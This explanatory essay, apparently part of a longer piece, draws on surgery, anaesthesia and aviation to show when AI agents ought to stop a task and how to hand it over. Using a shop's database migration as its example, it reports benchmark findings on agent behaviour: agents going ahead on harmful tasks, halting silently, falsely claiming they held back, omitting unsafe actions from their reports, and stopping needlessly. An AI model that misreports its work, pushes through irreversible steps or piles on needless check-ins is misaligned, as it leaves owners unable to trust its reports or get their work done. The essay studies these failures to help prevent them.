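Raising concerns early works only for problems that someone could have foreseen. *Mismatch Between Preoperative Airway Assessment and Unanticipated Difficult Tracheal Intubation* (Kitsiripant, Jitpakdee and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the patients whose windpipes were unexpectedly hard to get a tube into had shown no obvious warning signs, and the difficulty became clear during the attempt. This is partly because of how the researchers chose their cases, since a patient with obvious warning signs would seldom count as a surprise. But some patients do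 turn out to be difficult without obvious warning, and a doctor who relied on declining difficult cases beforehand would have no plan for them.

The shop's agent could have asked at the start whether anything besides the website wrote to the old database. It would have learned about a program that had been running for years, but not about one that the colleague switched on after step four.

### Leaving part of a gallbladder behind

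Surgeons sometimes stop partway, and they plan for it. Removing a gallbladder through small cuts is one of the most common operations. The surgeon has to cut the short duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and the worst common mistake is to cut the main duct itself. Bile duct injuries can cause lifelong illness, and *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* (Rauf, Echevarria and colleagues, 2026) puts their rate at about 0.4–1.5%.

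To prevent this, the surgeon must obtain what the profession calls the critical view of safety before cutting. It has three conditions:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and scar tissue from the area around the duct.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- Exactly two structures, the duct and an artery, enter the gallbladder.

This is effectively a commit check, made just before an irreversible cut. Rauf and colleagues also recommend deliberate pauses before entering the area, whenever the anatomy is unclear, and immediately before dividing anything. They encourage surgeons to call in a colleague, citing evidence that a second opinion can prevent misidentification in nearly a fifth of difficult cases.

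The surgeon changes the plan when inflammation or scarring makes safe identification impossible. The preferred fallback is to remove most of the gallbladder and leave the part nearest the ducts. If that is too dangerous, the surgeon can drain the gallbladder and close, then operate again after six to twelve weeks. Rauf and colleagues point out that switching to open surgery, which is often listed as a fallback, only changes the surgeon's access. The surgeon still has to decide what to remove.

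Studies suggest that removing only part of the gallbladder makes bile duct injury, which is grave, less likely, but makes bile leaks, which doctors can usually treat with a drain or an endoscope, more likely. The *2020 World Society of Emergency Surgery updated guidelines* describe a comparison of 46 patients who had a partial removal with 105 matched patients who had a complete one. None of the partial-removal patients had a bile duct injury, while four of the complete-removal patients did. Rauf and colleagues, apparently describing the same study, report that bile leaked in 13% of the partial removals and 3.8% of the complete ones.

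Four injuries are too few to show that one operation is safer. If both were equally risky, all four injuries would fall in the larger group about 23% of the time. *Bailout for the Difficult Gallbladder* found a larger difference, with injuries in one of 42 partial removals through small cuts (2.4%) and five of 29 complete removals through open surgery (17.2%). But this comparison covers only 71 patients, and surgeons may have chosen open surgery for the harder cases.

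The evidence on draining the gallbladder and removing it later is more limited. In one 19-year series of 757 operations, surgeons emptied the gallbladder with a needle in 5.3% of patients, or about 40 people. The needle caused no complications. Later removal succeeded in 72.5% of these patients, so for roughly a quarter, stopping did not lead to the planned removal.

### Doing the minimum and finishing later

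Damage-control surgery is a fallback for badly injured patients who would die during a full repair. The surgeon stops the bleeding and any leak from the bowel, then closes the abdomen temporarily. Intensive care staff warm the patient and restore the blood's ability to clot, and the surgeon completes the repair in a later operation.

*The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* recommends damage-control surgery, which postpones the full repair, for severely injured patients who are in shock from blood loss, are still bleeding, and whose blood isn't clotting. It also recommends it for certain combined injuries. Other reasons to postpone the full repair include a low body temperature, acidic blood, and a repair that would take too long. If none of these conditions is present, the surgeon should do the full repair at once.

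Damage control surgery is persuasive in theory, but the evidence that it improves outcomes is weak. *Outcomes of damage control laparotomy after trauma in low and middle-income countries* gives typical death rates of 10–25% in rich countries, but we can't tell from these rates whether the same patients would have done worse with a full repair. *Evidence for use of damage control surgery and damage control interventions* (Roberts, Bobrovitz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and found 59 proposed triggers for damage control. Only six had evidence that patients did better with damage control than with a full repair. No study had tested whether surgeons facing the same situation would make the same choice.

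In damage control surgery, surgeons stop an operation early and finish it later. According to *Variation in use of damage control laparotomy for trauma by trauma centers*, 12 American hospitals in one trial used it on 33% to 83% of patients who needed urgent abdominal surgery, with no significant difference in deaths between hospitals. Since survivors of damage control often suffer serious complications, some hospitals may be stopping too early. Roberts and colleagues conclude that surgeons should reserve it for patients who can't have the full operation.

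The second operation also needs a trigger. *Abbreviated emergency laparotomy in the non-trauma setting* describes a trial of 232 patients with severe abdominal infection. Surgeons reopened half of them on a schedule and the other half only if their condition called for it. In the scheduled group, 94% had a second operation, compared with 42% in the other group, but deaths and illness from the infection did not differ significantly. A fixed date for resuming a task can likewise create needless work if somebody is watching the task closely. The shop's owner is not watching a database hour by hour, so a date is probably still better there.

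### Limiting the number of attempts

Before many operations, an anaesthetist gives drugs that stop the patient breathing and then passes a tube into the windpipe. If the first attempt fails, trying again sometimes works, but each attempt can cause swelling or bleeding that makes the next one harder. The American Society of Anesthesiologists therefore advises doctors to limit their attempts and stop if they don't succeed, according to *When Our “Best” Isn’t Good Enough*. The 2015 guideline of Britain's Difficult Airway Society set the limit at three attempts, plus a fourth by a more experienced colleague.

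The British guideline also specified the next step in advance. *Bronchoscope-Guided Airway Rescue via an I-gel™ for Haematoma-Induced Airway Obstruction* explains that the doctor inserts a device that sits above the voice box and delivers oxygen without entering the windpipe. Once oxygen is flowing, the team can "stop and think". It can wake the patient, operate with the device in place, use the device to guide a tube into the windpipe, or cut an airway through the neck. If the surgery isn't urgent, waking the patient should be the first choice.

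The doctor restores oxygen before deliberating, because the patient can't survive a long discussion without it. Likewise, the shop's agent should rescue the orders already at risk before it works out a new plan for the migration.

The patient in that report had a blood clot pressing on the airway after neck surgery. Waking the patient, the right fallback in most cases, would have been dangerous because the airway might have closed again. The team instead passed a tube through the device and went back to the operating theatre. The guideline allowed for such exceptions by listing several fallbacks.

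Little direct evidence shows how much the limits help. *When Our "Best" Isn't Good Enough* estimates that doctors can neither place a tube nor get air in by other means in only 0.0019% to 0.04% of cases. It attributes much of the rarity of difficult airways to better cameras and scopes.

### Why people carry on too long

Aviation researchers use the term plan continuation bias for the tendency to keep to a plan after conditions have turned against it. Landing is the standard example. Airlines require pilots to be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport. Otherwise the approach is unstable, and they should climb away and try again (a go-around). The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) estimated that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

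That figure doesn't prove bias by itself, because some crews may see a small error that they can easily correct, and a go-around has risks of its own. But a rule that pilots follow only 3% of the time has little effect on their decisions. One likely reason is that conditions tend to get worse gradually, so a change doesn't seem necessary at any single moment. The runway is also close, and most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing. A pilot who has ignored the rule many times without trouble has wrongly learned that it is too strict.

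Surgeons face similar pressure. Rauf and colleagues warn against feeling compelled to complete an operation, and say that asking a colleague for help is not a sign of weakness.

Fixed triggers help with part of this because people can choose them in advance, before they are tired, hurried or close to finishing. They also give a junior colleague something definite to point to. But a trigger works only if people obey it, as the go-around figure shows. It also has to measure the right thing, and a rule about late orders would not have revealed the gift-card balances.

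Unlike a cockpit rule, software can enforce the trigger. The owner could set the database to reject any delete command within a month of the last write, even if the agent is sure that deletion is right.

A trigger also has to start a fallback, which a limit on the number of steps does not do by itself. A better rule for the shop would be that after two failed attempts to copy the late orders, the agent leaves the old database alone, tells the warehouse to check both systems, and reports to the owner.

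### Whether agents stop when they should

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in each pair were identical except for one change. The agent should complete one task, but the change made the other impossible, harmful or unclear, so there the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent scored on a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

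The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the others.

In 97 of the pairs, the agent could discover the reason to stop only by using its tools. The table shows how often four of the stronger models handled both tasks correctly in those pairs.

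| Model | A critical tool fails | Sources contradict each other | A risk emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 36.7% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 26.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 30.0% | 60.7% |

Each column covers only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so small differences mean little. But contradictory sources were the hardest of the eight categories, averaging 28% across the models. The shop's late orders are an example, because the matching counts from step four contradict the newer orders in the old database.

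In 74% of the cases where agents failed to stop in these 97 pairs, the evidence had already appeared in a tool's output. In the clinic-booking test by Kadu and colleagues, by contrast, the final screen usually showed the agent nothing unusual. Agents need to see the evidence in order to stop, but seeing it is often not enough.

The models were no more careful when the consequences were irreversible. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. This would have left the traveller without a flight, and the models should have checked for that half-finished state before cancelling.

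Agents also failed to stop properly in different ways. Across all the tasks that called for restraint:

- 59.9% of runs ended in a clear refusal or question.
- 19.7% went ahead without objecting.
- 17.8% took no critical action but never told the user why.
- 2.6% took the action and then told the user that they had held back.

The silent halts do no immediate harm in a simulation, but in the shop, one after step five could be as bad as a wrong action, because the owner would believe the move was still going well. The false claims of restraint are rarer but worse, because they discourage people from checking.

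Language models generated the tasks and another model judged the answers, though human reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample of tasks as well designed. A more important limitation is that the right response was always to finish the job, refuse, or ask. No task required further work, such as rescuing orders, before the agent stopped, so the scores don't measure whether agents can find a safe stopping point.

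Tests with impossible tasks give similar results. The best-known models in *STT-Arena* recognised about half of its impossible tasks. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier test, ToolBeHonest, in which frontier models scored 37–45% on recognising tasks they could not solve with their tools.

### The cost of stopping too often

Deployed agents do stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, its programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

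| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude itself sorted these stops into categories. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures show that the agent asks more when tasks are harder, but not whether it asks before the actions that matter most.

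In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked before every action would interrupt its user about 125 times for each irreversible one, and most people would read the later questions less carefully. Anthropic's constitution lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the faults Claude should avoid.

The *AgentAbstain* scores allow a rough estimate of the trade-off between stopping when necessary and completing ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% of the tasks it should have done and correctly held back on 79.0% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 90.5% and 65.4%. If 50 in every 1,000 tasks called for stopping, Opus would wrongly go ahead on about seven fewer of them than Gemini but fail about 133 more of the ordinary tasks. Opus is therefore the better choice only if a missed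 stop does at least about 20 times as much harm as a failed ordinary task, which is easily true when the task is deleting a database but probably not when it is formatting a report.

The same agent may do both jobs, so its threshold for stopping should depend on the action. The shop's agent can choose between two copying tools on its own and mention the choice later. It should ask before the deletion, even if it is fairly sure.

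### What a good handover contains

When an agent stops for good, somebody else has to continue from the state it leaves. Surgeons have the same problem when they remove only part of a gallbladder. Rauf and colleagues stress clear records in these cases, because stones can form again in the part that remains, and a doctor who believes the whole gallbladder is gone may not think to look for them.

A handover should cover five things. With invented figures, the shop's agent might write:

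| Item | Handover |
|---|---|
| Urgent | Marketplace orders are still going into the old database, about 12 an hour. The warehouse will miss them unless it checks both databases or someone redirects the program. |
| Done | I backed up the old database, copied every order in it at 11:00, and confirmed that the totals matched. The website has used the new database since 11:15. |
| Changed | By 14:00, 36 newer orders had arrived in the old database. The 11:00 backup does not contain them. |
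| Half finished | I have copied those 36 orders across but have not compared them with the originals. I have not emailed customers. |
| Cannot be undone | Nothing so far. Deleting the old database now would destroy any order that arrived after 14:00, so please don't delete it or close the account. |

The urgent item comes first because the owner may read only one line before going into a meeting. The warning about deletion matters because the original plan's next step is still "delete the old database", and someone trying to help might continue from there. If the agent has departed from the plan or used unusual access, the handover should include that too.

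The agent shouldn't write this report from memory. The agents that Jha and colleagues studied often left unsafe actions out of their final reports, and the history of a long task may no longer fit in the model's context window. The surrounding software can fill in the completed actions from its log, and the agent can query both databases for their current state. The agent can then add what the log doesn't contain, such as its reason for suspecting the marketplace program.

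Even after the agent sends the message, it is the only one looking after the task until the owner or somebody else accepts it. Until then, it should keep copying late orders if its mandate allows. It should also agree on who will do what. If the owner replies "thanks, I'll talk to her about the program", the agent still needs to know who will copy the orders that arrive before that conversation.
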